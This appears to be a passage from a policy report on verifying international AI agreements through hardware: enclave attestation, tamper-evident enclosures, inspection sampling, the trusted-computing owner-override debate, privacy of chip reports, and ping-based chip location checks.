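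Signatures like these are useful to customers who trust Google and want to know that their work is running in a Google building. In a treaty, the operator is the party under suspicion, so its own signature adds almost no assurance. Even an honest private operator has to obey its government. The forum post gives the example of national security letters, which let the US government demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023.

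Proof of Cloud, a project by several blockchain companies, sends human witnesses to confirm that a particular machine is at a particular provider's site. This approach is closer to what a treaty needs, because a verifier could send its own witnesses. But someone has to check every processor individually, and a visit shows only where the machine was on that day. The project has specified continuous monitoring but not deployed it.

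Arms control already has methods for watching a site continuously. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that both sides jointly monitor a data center's fences, cameras, and equipment gates. It cites the START nuclear treaty as a precedent and estimates that this would be feasible in less than two years. This monitoring is meant to stop chips from leaving unrecorded, but it does not show what staff do to the machines inside. To monitor that activity, Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident security cameras. Protective enclosures around the equipment are another option.

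Baker and colleagues also propose moving the test to a small "trusted cluster" that both sides secure. The verifier provides, guards and operates the chips, so it can be confident in the result. The prover controls the surrounding room and what leaves it. It limits outgoing data, supervises the operators, checks that nobody carries off a storage device, and may line the room with metal to block radio signals. Each side can then protect its own interest physically, without depending on an enclave that the other might be able to open.

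This arrangement looks like the best fit for testing finished models. It needs few chips and avoids replacing the existing stock, which Baker and colleagues calculate would cost $120 billion for 4 million H100s at $30,000 each. But a test on a separate cluster cannot show what the prover's other machines are doing, so the verifier would still need workload certificates or other evidence that the tested model is the one in use.

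Another way to reduce dependence on any single enclave is to run the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes the result more trustworthy, since a false score is harder to pass off when several systems have to agree, but it also puts secrets at greater risk, since a weakness in any one system could expose the model. Because the verifier would gain confidence while the prover took on more risk, the two would probably negotiate how many systems to use.

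### From one GPU to a full rack

Large models need many GPUs working together, which early GPU enclaves did not support. Schnabl and colleagues listed this as a limit in 2025. Ansari, relying on a 2024 source, repeated the point in April 2026 and called it the central limitation of using enclaves to govern AI. On that basis, enclaves were better suited to small tests on one GPU than to frontier training runs.

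NVIDIA's rack-wide confidential computing has made that assessment outdated. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that the company announced it in January 2026, and VentureBeat calls the Vera Rubin NVL72 the first platform of its kind. A verifier with a full rack of GPUs could probably run a private test on a much larger model than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

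Overseeing training is harder. A run on 10,000 GPUs would fill about 139 racks, and the verifier would need assurance about the connections within and between them. Trask and colleagues warned that larger clusters create more ways for information about a model to leak, such as through the timing of communication between GPUs, and called for research on this. It may make sense to start with finished models. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that if specially secured chips are scarce, states could reserve them for internationally verifiable tests of the final model and leave the training run unverified.

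Covering more chips does not make an enclave more resistant to its owner. The October 2025 research tested Intel and AMD processors, while the NVL72 uses NVIDIA's own Vera processors, so the research does not show whether the new rack would withstand physical access. A verifier would need separate evidence, ideally from outside experts free to examine the hardware. Ansari says enclaves still need research and development before governments could rely on them, and describes a substantial but narrowing gap between commercial attestation and a version that could resist a state with physical access.

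## Tamper-evident packaging and inspection

Intel and AMD do not promise that their enclaves will withstand someone who opens the machine, so that protection has to come from the packaging around the chip. Payment companies already handle PINs and card transactions with hardware security modules, which are small, dedicated computers that store secret keys and do encryption inside such packaging. These modules show what tamper protection can do and what it costs. But each one protects a single circuit card or box for its owner, and a treaty would have to protect many thousands of AI chips against their own owners.

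### From seals to self-erasing modules

The simplest protection is a passive seal, which has no electronics and shows damage if someone breaks it. Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM* describes a holographic seal on the removable lid of one of the company's hardware security modules. A seal cannot raise an alarm, so it only helps if someone inspects it. Entrust also uses switches that detect tampering with the lid, and baffles behind the vents to keep people from inserting objects.

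An active mesh is a layer of fine conductors around the circuits. Electronics inside the package monitor the mesh for any disturbance to detect an intrusion as it happens. The monitoring needs constant power, so the module carries a battery.

Designers then have to choose how the module reacts to tampering. By default, some of Thales' network modules only lock themselves. According to Thales' *Tamper Events*, overheating, removal of the card and intrusion into the case all trigger the lock, which stays on until a security officer clears the alarm. The owner can turn on a stricter setting that also deletes the module's user roles and key storage areas.

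IBM's modules have the most extensive tamper protection. *Operational Management Manual for the CEX7* (Smith, Arnold and Kisley, 2021) describes the IBM 4769, a payment-processing card. The card erases its secrets within 100 nanoseconds if someone disturbs its mesh, if the temperature or voltage becomes extreme, or if it loses both external and battery power. After that it can only run diagnostics, which help engineers find out what happened but do not recover any secrets.

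The erasure also serves as evidence of tampering. Each card has its own secret device key, and the owner's administration software checks the card's signature, much as attestation does for a GPU. A card that has erased its secrets no longer works and cannot pass this check, so Smith and colleagues conclude that the card needs no visual inspection. This could appeal to a verifier, because an electronic query is quicker than examining a seal and does not require opening the machine.

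### What the US standard requires

Buyers can compare these products through a US government standard, FIPS 140, which sets four levels of security for equipment that stores keys and does encryption. The current version is FIPS 140-3, or NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). It refers to an international standard for the detailed requirements. The consultancy page Corsec's *FIPS 140-3* explains that the new version keeps the four levels, with tamper evidence at Level 2 and detection and response at Level 3. A table from Utimaco (2021), which makes security modules, gives the physical requirements in the form used by the previous version, FIPS 140-2:

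| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade equipment |
| 2 | Locks or tamper evidence |
| 3 | Covers and doors that detect tampering and respond |
| 4 | A complete envelope that detects tampering and responds, plus safeguards against abnormal temperature and voltage |

A seal can therefore satisfy Level 2, while Level 4 needs something like IBM's mesh. NIST's *Certificate #4558* rates the IBM 4770, which IBM describes as its latest generation, at Level 4 under FIPS 140-2. The certificate's sunset date was September 21, 2026.

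Independent laboratories test the products, so buyers do not have to rely only on the manufacturer's claims. But US and Canadian agencies run the program, so a rival state might want its own tests. The standard is also designed for weaker opponents than a treaty verifier would face. NIST gives "hackers, political activists, and economic competitors" as examples of attackers, and says the main goal is to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain. A state that secretly broke an AI agreement might expect to gain far more than a card thief. NIST adds that meeting the standard does not guarantee that a particular module is secure. It makes the module's operator responsible for judging whether the protection is sufficient, but a treaty verifier could not leave that judgment to the operator.

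### Immediate erasure or lasting evidence

A defender usually wants a module to erase its keys as soon as someone tampers with it, which is meant to leave a thief with an unusable module. A broken seal helps much less, because the thief may have copied the keys long before anyone notices the damage. If a module is lost or stolen, Smith and colleagues advise the owner to treat every key in it as compromised, stop using those keys and tell everyone who relies on them.

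A verifier mainly needs to know whether the prover has opened the equipment, and can often wait for the answer, since exposing a violation is still useful weeks later. Lasting evidence matters more than speed, because the prover must not be able to repair or replace a broken seal before the inspectors arrive.

The verifier relies on the chip's signing key, so it would want the key erased as quickly as any defender would. But if the enclosure also erased the activity log, the verifier would lose the record of what the chip had been doing.

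The cause of an erasure also matters more to the verifier than to a bank, which can replace a dead card without ever learning whether a thief or a flat battery was responsible. The verifier has to know, because a flat battery is an accident, while tampering could be a treaty violation. Diagnostics might identify the cause, but both states would have to trust whoever carried them out.

### What the protection costs the owner

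Packaging that reacts to being opened makes a device difficult to repair and maintain. Owners can update the IBM 4769's firmware, but Smith and colleagues state that the card cannot be repaired. According to Thales' *HSM Tamper Behavior*, owners of one appliance can clean its air filter freely, but opening the panel that holds the fans counts as tampering. Thales discourages them from replacing the fans.

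These restrictions are tolerable for a payment card, which the owner can replace, but they would be harder to accept for AI servers, which are expensive and need regular maintenance. Baker and colleagues assumed a price of $30,000 per H100. At that price, an enclosure that permanently disabled eight chips would destroy $240,000 of hardware, even if nobody had tampered with it.

The sensors can cause false alarms because they react to environmental conditions as well as to tampering. IBM (2023) distinguishes "hard" from "soft" tamper events in a security policy for the 4770. Hard events include penetration of the mesh, a dead battery, and temperatures below about −38°C or above about 90°C, even in storage or transit. After a hard event, the card erases its secrets and never works again. Soft events include operating temperatures below about 0°C or above about 83°C. In these cases the card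 keeps its secrets and stops working until conditions return to normal.

This graded response spares the owner some losses, but a neglected battery can still destroy a card that nobody has tampered with. IBM recommends checking for a low battery as often as possible. The policy also allows owners to export their keys in encrypted form, so those who do this beforehand need not lose their keys if the card fails.

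Unlike an ordinary owner, the prover has to let a rival's staff into its data centers for inspections and make sure they do not steal or sabotage anything. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear arms control, where the host's representatives accompany inspectors continuously. Ansari notes that inspections take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Ansari also cites a proposed auditing framework whose highest level includes short-notice visits and destructive tests on samples of hardware. Its designers do not think that level is feasible yet.

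Protecting a separate monitoring device instead of the AI chip could reduce the cost. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which would record samples of the data passing between chips, and sensors that would measure things like power use. A false alarm would then disable a monitor but leave the AI chips intact, and technicians could service the servers without breaking a seal. The monitor's designers could also concentrate on security, whereas AI chip designers have to put performance first.

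Precise monitoring might require one device per chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. A state could use one per server rack if it accepted a larger margin of error. The most thorough network taps would also require changes to some of the most advanced components around the chips.

### Three kinds of adversary

How strong the packaging has to be depends on who might attack it. Ansari criticizes the policy literature for treating "tamper-proof" as a property that hardware either has or lacks, and divides potential adversaries into three tiers:

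| Tier | Likely attacks | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial actors avoiding license fees or reporting rules | Mostly through software and firmware | Properly enforced secure boot, signed firmware and hardware roots of trust |
| Well-resourced non-state actors in permissive jurisdictions | Physical attacks on selected devices, with equipment that anyone can buy | Hardening that makes evasion cost more than compliance |
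| States with specialized chip-analysis laboratories | Almost any attack on an individual chip, or compromise before delivery | Evidence that inspectors can later detect |

Existing chips have some version of the protections that Ansari recommends against commercial actors. The design of the hardware starts to matter against the second tier. Some proposals would spread thousands of tiny security circuits across each chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Based on experience with smartcards and payment terminals, Ansari doubts that this leaves enough room for defenses against physical attack. An enclosure can instead concentrate its defenses in one hardened boundary.

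Ansari gives up on a chip that no state can open, because a national laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip. Repeating the work on thousands of chips, however, would be too expensive to be plausible, even for a state. The agreement therefore needs hardware that keeps a trace of the attack, which inspectors could find by examining the device, cutting a chip open for analysis, or noticing inconsistencies in a registry of chips. Ansari compares this standard to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear facilities.

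Any packaging can probably be defeated. One hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken the guarantees of hardware security modules whenever they got hold of them. A treaty that required perfect tamper-proofing might therefore never begin. However, the number of chips in a large AI project helps the verifier, because a prover would have to tamper with many devices and would leave many traces.

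The claim about scale is less well supported. Ansari gives no cost per chip, and the October 2025 attack on Intel and AMD enclaves was cheap. That attack did not involve opening a mesh like IBM's, but it shows that physical attacks are not always slow and expensive. The argument also depends on each device having its own secret, as IBM's cards and NVIDIA's GPUs do. If many devices shared a secret, one successful attack could affect all of them.

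### Evidence that someone has to read

Tamper-evident packaging is useful only if inspectors check it. For the monitoring devices, Baker and colleagues propose tamper-evident enclosures, "a random sample of which would be routinely inspected", and ideally tamper-proofing as well. They would treat security cameras similarly, and inspectors would check them on site for tampering.

This supports Ansari's standard but makes it more demanding, because sealed hardware has to come with a right of access and a staff of inspectors. The inspectors have to choose enclosures at random, since a prover who knew which ones they would open could tamper only with the others. Baker and colleagues' preference for additional tamper-proofing also makes sense, because every obstacle increases the work a violation takes and the number of people who know about it.

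Inspections may also come too late. If a forbidden training run takes three months and inspectors come once a year, they may find the broken seals long after the model is finished. The discovery could still have diplomatic consequences, but nobody could undo the training. Nuclear inspectors similarly worry that a state could turn material into a weapon between visits. The right frequency for AI inspections would depend on how quickly a state could gain something important by cheating.

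Remote queries could cover the time between visits. If a device erased its signing key when someone opened it, the verifier would notice at the next query. Inspectors would still need to visit to confirm that the detection system was intact and to investigate any device that had stopped responding.

### How many devices to inspect

Inspectors do not have to examine everything. The mathematics is the same as for other kinds of arms control, and Forden (2019), in *Arms Control Opportunities for Inherently Safe and Secure Nuclear Command, Control*, a report from the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, works it out for warheads. Suppose that a state has declared *M* warheads and secretly diverted *K* of them, and that inspectors check *N* chosen at random. The probability that they find nothing wrong is:

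$$P = \frac{M-K}{M} \times \frac{M-K-1}{M-1} \times \cdots \times \frac{M-K-N+1}{M-N+1}$$

Each fraction is the chance that the next warhead is in order, given that all the previous ones were. The numerator and denominator both fall by one each time because inspectors do not check the same warhead twice.

Forden uses an arsenal of 1,550 warheads, the limit under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia. If the state has diverted 89 of them (5.7 percent), the first warhead checked still has about a 94 percent chance (1,461 in 1,550) of being in order, so a single check is weak evidence. But the chance that 50 checked warheads are all in order is only about 5 percent. Inspectors who check 50 and find no problem can therefore be 95 percent confident that the state has diverted no more than 89.

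With the same 50 checks, inspectors could be 99.9 percent confident only that the state had diverted no more than 197 warheads, or 12.7 percent. To rule out smaller diversions with that confidence, they would have to check more warheads.

Sampling is much worse at finding small violations. A state that diverted a single warhead would have only a 50 in 1,550 chance, about 3 percent, of being caught. The 95 percent figure applies to diversions of about 89 or more warheads, so a footnote in Forden's report is too strong when it describes the figure as leaving a 5 percent chance of diverting "any warhead" undetected.

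Even so, the deterrent may be stronger than these numbers suggest. Forden reports that many policymakers think a country would be very unlikely to accept even a 50 percent chance of being caught. Confidence also grows as inspectors return over the years and visit different sites.

The time each check takes limits how many checks inspectors can make. Radiation measurements on a warhead may take a minute or less, but someone first has to move the weapon to a central location, and few existing proposals cover warheads already mounted on missiles. Forden therefore suggests building an electronic identity check into each warhead. Similarly, inspectors of AI hardware could check a larger sample with seals they could read in seconds than with seals that required shutting down and dismantling a server.

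The same reasoning favors inspectors of AI hardware when a violation involves many devices, but the formula assumes a complete list of devices, a random choice that the prover cannot influence, and an inspection that always recognizes a problem. These assumptions would need checking, and the last may be harder to meet for AI hardware than for warheads. A diverted warhead is missing or replaced by a fake, while an altered chip or monitor might still be there and appear to work normally. If inspectors sometimes overlooked signs of tampering, the true confidence would be lower than the formula gives.

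### How soon the hardware could be ready

Tamper-responding packaging for small devices has been on sale for years, but for AI chips it is still mostly a proposal. Baker and colleagues list designing and manufacturing suitable tamper-proof server enclosures among the main open challenges. Such an enclosure would have to surround much larger equipment than IBM's mesh does, and let power, data and heat pass through.

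The best-developed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, the enclosure-based design that the IFP essay recommends prototyping. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that developers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. It judged that the vast majority of verification methods still needed years of research.

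Later assessments give little sign that this work has moved so quickly. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had built the design or tested it against physical attacks, and rated it as needing research and development. Ansari quotes the design's proposers as confident that some variant is feasible. But they expect that early versions may have to compromise on security and that reaching high physical standards "could take several years".

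Ansari estimates that the mechanisms a multilateral treaty would need most will take six to eight years or more, including the time for new chips to become widespread. Work that began in 2026 would finish between 2032 and 2034 at the earliest. Ansari worries that this could be too late, because governments can most easily require new features while only a few companies make advanced chips. That advantage erodes by about 2032 in the pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in the optimistic one.

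These dates are rough. Ansari based the readiness ratings on published literature, without a formal survey of experts, and acknowledges that companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. Retrofitted monitors could arrive sooner than redesigned chips, since states would not have to wait for new hardware to replace the old.

Physical inspection is the exception, as Ansari rates it deployable now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that greater access, such as visits to data centers, can often substitute for technology that is not ready. States could start by counting chips and installing cameras, then add sealed monitors once both sides accepted a design.

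## Privacy and the owner's control over what the device reports

A verifier can rely on a device only if the device's owner cannot make it report falsely. An owner may want to falsify reports for reasons other than cheating, since an accurate report can expose trade secrets or let a company refuse service to people who use a rival's software. Computer makers and their critics argued about this in the early 2000s, when the devices were personal computers and the reports went mostly to software and media companies.

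### The owner override proposal

The argument was about trusted computing, an industry project to add security hardware to ordinary PCs. A consortium now called the Trusted Computing Group specified a chip, the trusted platform module (TPM), that stores keys, measures the software a computer loads and signs reports of the measurements. Linux Journal's *Take Control of TCPA* explained that defenders could use the measurements to detect an intruder's changes to the operating system, and that the chip could then withhold its keys.

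Seth Schoen, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, accepted much of this in *Trusted Computing* (2003) but objected to remote attestation. Without it, a website could not know for certain what software a visitor was running. Some banks claimed to require Microsoft's browser, so customers set other browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's. Attestation would prevent this, and a company with enough market power could use it to shut out its rivals' software.

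Owners could decline to attest, but that would not protect them much. Schoen wrote in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that a site that insisted on a report would receive "the whole truth or a highly suspicious 'No Comment'". The Canadian consumer group PIAC (2014) also warned that people who refused might lose access to some servers and transactions. A treaty would deliberately put the same pressure on states. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers could presume a violation if a state refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

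Schoen's remedy was "owner override", an idea that Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002) had sketched a year earlier. A TPM stores its measurements in registers and normally signs the values held there. Owner override would let an owner who was physically at the computer make the chip sign a report as if the registers held other values, and the recipient would not be able to tell the difference.

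With owner override, the recipient of an attestation can no longer learn whether the software has changed, only whether it has changed without the owner's knowledge. That is enough for most defenders. A virus could not use the override, and a company that owned its employees' computers could still check them, because only the company would have the owner's credentials. CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing*, a post on a Princeton University blog, agreed that owner override would preserve most of the security benefits.

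In *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8* (2003), Schoen compared the owner's position to that of a voter in a secret ballot, quoting the economist Thomas Schelling. Voters who cannot prove how they voted are safe from threats, because nobody can check whether they obeyed. A state in an arms-control agreement, by contrast, wants to be able to prove what it did, since its rival may agree to limits only in exchange for proof.

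### Why override would defeat verification

Critics replied that nobody would trust a report that the owner could have made up. *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), an unsigned blog post, compared owner override to fixing the limitations of certificates by letting anyone forge them, and suggested that EFF might as well ask for attestation to be removed. The post also argued that attestation would make new services possible, so EFF could not assume the same services would exist without it. This argument was weak for bank customers, who already had online banking, but it is stronger for a treaty, which states might never sign without a way to check compliance.

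The legal scholar Stefan Bechtold argued in *Owner Override* (2003) that the proposal was too narrow, because companies could still lock out rival programs in other ways, and too broad, because it would undermine every service that has to guard against malicious users. His *Owner Override and Distributed Computing* (2003) gives the example of a project that spreads a calculation across many people's computers and needs to exclude participants who tamper with it.

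Schoen had already conceded that owner override rules out trusting a remote computer while distrusting its owner, which is what a treaty verifier has to do. In *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95* (2004), Schoen also recorded an objection from the consortium's members that comes close to the treaty case. A company that shared trade secrets under a contract might want to enforce the terms on its partner's computers, and owner override would help the partner break its commitments.

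Schoen considered the market for such uses mostly speculative. Confidential computing has since created one, because cloud customers rely on reports from machines the provider owns. Owner override would let the provider falsify those reports, so it would now undermine a commercial service as well as a treaty.

Bechtold, one of several people who looked for a compromise, proposed keeping the reports accurate and limiting by law how recipients could use them. A service could reject insecure software but not a competitor's program that was equally secure. Bechtold admitted that companies could easily pass off anticompetitive motives as security concerns. A treaty could also restrict how states use what they learn, but they would still know any secrets the reports had revealed about their rivals.

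Klaus Kursawe and Christian Stüble proposed letting owners send a false report as long as they attached the true one in encrypted form. According to *Owner Override III* (Bechtold, 2004), the encryption would use the public key of the TPM's manufacturer. The true report would still exist if a dispute arose, but two rival states would have to agree on who could decrypt it, and they might not trust the manufacturer.

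Schoen asked whether organizations that distrust each other could trust each other's devices without exposing the public to the same demands. One idea was to let only specified, registered parties check a chip's reports, after making a deliberate arrangement offline. Schoen had not worked out a mechanism, but this is the compromise that best fits a treaty, because a treaty's parties are few and known in advance. A comment published by Stanford CIS (2005) concluded that the attestation problem probably had no perfect solution.

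### What reports can reveal

The reports that people have proposed for AI chips could reveal far more than which browser someone uses. They fall into roughly five kinds:

- Device identity. Each TPM comes with a built-in key and certificate, which Network Computing's *Trusted Computing* describes as a privacy risk because they tie the chip to a particular computer and user. In a data center, the identities of all the chips add up to an inventory.
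- Location. Signal delays can show roughly where a chip is, typically only to the level of a country, according to Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. A measuring point close to the chip can be much more precise.
- Software. The version numbers that help an owner find outdated machines would also help an intruder. For consumers, Schoen thought the question of which software they use was not very intrusive but could matter economically, for instance if a company used the answer to force an upgrade.
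- Workload. Ansari notes that cloud providers already record the type of chips a customer uses, the hours, the network layout and the power draw. Using measurements like these, classifiers identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures, though nobody was trying to disguise the work.
- Model design. The declarations that Baker and colleagues propose would include model weights, training code, training data and usage data. The usage data could contain private questions from the model's users.

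Baker and colleagues consider information about who owns the chips less sensitive than information about what the chips do, because weights and algorithms would directly benefit a competitor. Their framework therefore keeps declarations about use inside confidential computing or a jointly secured cluster and releases only a small amount of information, such as whether the state has complied. An adversary could still use a list of data centers to choose military targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that a similar risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

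### Proving that a device is genuine without naming it

Device identity was the first of these problems that the Trusted Computing Group tried to solve. In its original scheme, the computer attested through a third party that replaced the computer's identity with a pseudonym. Schoen doubted that this would protect anyone, because the recipient of the attestation could insist on third parties that protected privacy badly.

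The group's next solution, direct anonymous attestation, lets a chip prove that it belongs to a group of genuine devices without revealing which one it is. It works roughly as follows:

1. An issuer, such as the manufacturer, confirms that the chip is genuine and certifies a secret inside it.
2. When someone requests a report, the chip attaches a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a certified secret. This kind of proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the secret and its certificate stay hidden.
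3. The recipient checks the proof with the issuer's public key. Every genuine chip passes the same check, so the recipient cannot tell them apart.

A recipient may still have a good reason to recognize a chip it has dealt with before. The scheme therefore has an option called a Named Base, in which the recipient supplies a name for the chip to use in its report. The recipient can then tell whether two reports made with the same name came from the same chip. Schoen objected that companies that wanted to track people could all use the same name. Users could at least see this happening, but they might have little choice about accepting it.

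Anonymity is a bigger problem for a treaty that counts chips. If a state declares 10,000 chips and the verifier receives 10,000 anonymous reports, the reports prove that genuine chips signed them, but not that 10,000 different chips did. The verifier must be able to link reports from the same chip, which Schoen wanted to prevent on home computers.

Some checks require matching a report to a particular chip, which linking alone does not allow. Ansari describes one such check, a registry that would track each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for material. Inspectors who want to examine a chip after a suspicious result also need to know which chip produced it. Baker and colleagues say that declaring individual chips is not strictly necessary but makes verification easier. Ansari also passes on a warning that corrupt or oppressive policymakers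 could misuse chip registries.

Even where a treaty could allow devices to report anonymously, the recipient of the reports may be able to withdraw that anonymity. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could check their location anonymously, so that an authority could not single one out. But they acknowledge that the authority could refuse to answer any chip that did not identify itself.

### Personal devices and data centers

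The case for the owner's control is strongest for personal devices, because an individual deals with many companies and can rarely negotiate with any of them. Loutfi and Jøsang (2016), in *Privacy Concerns of TPM 2.0*, counted a billion devices with TPMs and noted that critics blamed attestation for letting third parties breach users' privacy. Schoen considered anonymous attestation only the second-best solution for the public, after not demanding reports from them at all, because it hides who people are but does not stop companies from dictating which software they use.

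A data center's owner is a company or a state, which can negotiate the contents of the reports before accepting them. Identifying a data center chip also reveals little about any individual. Requiring reports that the owner cannot change is therefore more reasonable, especially if the owner's government has agreed to them in exchange for the same information from its rival.

However, a data center also holds information belonging to its customers, who may include hospitals, banks and millions of chatbot users who had no part in negotiating the treaty. Ansari notes that monitoring would also have to comply with customer privacy laws, including the rules on transferring data between the European Union and the United States.

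Attestation could also expose the owner's private data. Schoen warned that a program could use it to set up an encrypted channel to its developer that the computer's owner could not read, and could send personal data through it. More generally, Schoen argued that platforms "good at keeping secrets from their owners" create risks that are hard to reduce. Under a treaty, the owner would face this risk from a rival state, which is a strong reason to keep reports short and in a format that both sides can inspect.

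### Scale as a privacy protection

Baker and colleagues protect personal devices by excluding them from verification. They set their threshold at thousands of high-end chips running for months, partly to avoid intruding on small clusters and even consumer hardware. Another reason is that random samples and approximate measurements may not be enough to distinguish a small violation from statistical noise.

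They suggest that the threshold could be even higher, perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips, since frontier AI development was already approaching that scale in early 2025. They also avoid defining the threshold by the performance of today's chips, because consumer products may later have computing power that only industry has now.

The threshold leaves a gap because small-scale use can also be dangerous. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear whether a frontier model has to run at scale to cause harm, and that small models may often be enough for narrow military purposes. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation originally used to train that model. A state or company could therefore do significant work without reaching the threshold.

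One possible response is to control the model instead of every computer. Baker and colleagues suggest that on-chip features or network taps might keep a frontier model's weights encrypted so that only other chips with the same protections could use them. This would extend verification to small-scale uses of that model while leaving other small-scale computing alone. It would not cover models trained outside the system.

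Petrie and colleagues also suggest that owners who could prove their chips were in small clusters, with limited connections to the outside, might not have to report in detail what they were doing. They would still have to report how the chips were connected, so this exemption would give less privacy than leaving the hardware out altogether.

The threshold will probably come under pressure to rise as consumer hardware improves, so that it keeps sparing ordinary people, and to fall as more efficient algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less computation. Ansari cites a warning that a threshold low enough to catch dangerous small models would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot hold back a particular capability indefinitely. They would use it to monitor frontier AI, so that governments could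 understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before they spread.

### Whether a check can reveal only compliance

Ansari and the IFP essay differ on how much a state must reveal about the large projects that remain in scope to prove that it is complying. Ansari argues that "perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension", and that each method of protecting privacy trades off against the strength of verification. The IFP essay is much more optimistic, claiming that new hardware could attest that a model had passed an evaluation "without needing to reveal any information beyond that fact".

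Petrie and colleagues, whose report the IFP essay cites, explain how this could work for a limit on training. A processor attached to each AI chip would issue a signed receipt for the computation it contributed. Suppose three groups of chips contributed 2 × 10²⁴, 3 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁴ operations to a model. The processors would add these up to 9 × 10²⁴ and then issue a simpler receipt, stating only that the total was below 10²⁵. The verifier would see this last receipt but not the exact total or how the owner had divided the work.

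The results of a private evaluation, such as the Gemini pilot, reveal very little of the model. A thousand pass-or-fail answers contain at most 1,000 bits of information, while a model with a billion 16-bit weights contains 16 billion. Still, a single answer could be sensitive if it showed, for example, that a state's model could help design a weapon.

The IFP claim is therefore plausible for a precise question that a computer can answer, provided that the hardware is secure, but less convincing for other questions. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a device cannot automatically check a claim that nobody can define precisely, such as that a model is "safe". In that case, the verifier might have to send someone to examine the detailed receipts in a controlled room, taking away only what they could remember. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an AI agent might eventually do this job with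 stronger guarantees of secrecy.

If the verifier's test questions are secret, the owner cannot be sure that they concern only compliance. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the answers to a pass or a fail and blocking direct access to the weights. The verifier could also show the owner more of the test, but that would make cheating easier. Human testers could adapt their questions to what they found, but preventing them from learning secrets would be harder than with a fixed program.

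Compute accounting, which could also show that a developer had not trained a forbidden model, requires especially broad access because the receipts have to cover all of the chips' work, including work unrelated to AI. Even if the final statement were a single sentence, the devices would have to process information about every customer to produce it. Zero-knowledge proofs could in theory verify some claims without special hardware, but the IFP essay calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI.

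Privacy is hardest to preserve when a check gives an ambiguous result. Baker and colleagues say the verifier could then ask for clarification, start a focused investigation or demand more intrusive checks. An innocent owner with a faulty device might have to reveal much more than the original test required. States that care about secrecy would want to agree in advance on what inspectors could ask to see in such cases.

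## Location checks, remote shutdown and the backdoor dispute

Most of the checks described so far end with a signed report, and the chip keeps running whatever the report contains. Some politicians and researchers have proposed AI chips that also show where they are, or that stop working unless someone else approves. The US Congress, the Chinese government and NVIDIA have argued about these two ideas since 2025, and the word "backdoor" has often been used for both.

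### Reporting, locating and disabling

An ordinary attestation reports a fact about the chip, such as which firmware it has loaded. A location check also produces a report, but it relies on computers elsewhere because the chip cannot reliably establish its own position. Remote shutdown goes beyond reporting, because it gives someone other than the owner control over whether the chip works.

| Function | What the chip does | What an attacker who took over the system could do |
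|---|---|---|
| Reporting a fact | Signs a statement about its software or work | Spread false statements or learn secrets |
| Reporting location | Answers signals that distant servers time | Falsify the chip's position or learn where it is |
| Disabling | Stops or slows down, on command or when permission runs out | Stop the owner's work |

Any of these functions could be a backdoor if the owner had not agreed to it. A location check, for example, is a backdoor if it is hidden but not if it is written into the contract. Even remote shutdown would not be a backdoor if the owner had agreed to it, but it could still stop the owner's machines at a bad moment.

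The functions can also work together. A licensing system might prevent a chip from starting if it had failed a location check, so the chip's ability to run would depend on a report. Baker and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which a chip stays restricted until it receives confirmation that its activity records have arrived.

### Timing a signal

Satellite navigation is a poor way to find a chip inside a data center. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article from an AI news publication, explains that GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls and easy to fake. The leading alternative is to measure signal delay, a method also called ping-based location verification. It works roughly as follows:

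1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip.
2. The chip replies, using its secret key to prove which chip it is.
3. The server measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be.
4. Other landmark servers do the same, and the chip must lie within all of their limits.

If *t* is the time for the round trip and *c* is the speed of light, the chip's distance *d* from the server satisfies:

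$$d \le \frac{c \times t}{2}$$

The division by two accounts for the signal's round trip. Light covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 150 kilometers of distance. If a chip sold to a Malaysian company answers a server in Kuala Lumpur in 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometers from the server, so it is not in China.

The chip is probably much closer than that, because signals travel about a third slower in optical fiber and lose more time in network equipment. These delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, so a slow reply is a reason to investigate but does not prove that anyone has moved the chip.

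### Accuracy, cost and limits

*Tracking AI Chips* (CSET, 2026), a September report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, assesses location checks as a way to catch smugglers. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have evaded the rules on a large scale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

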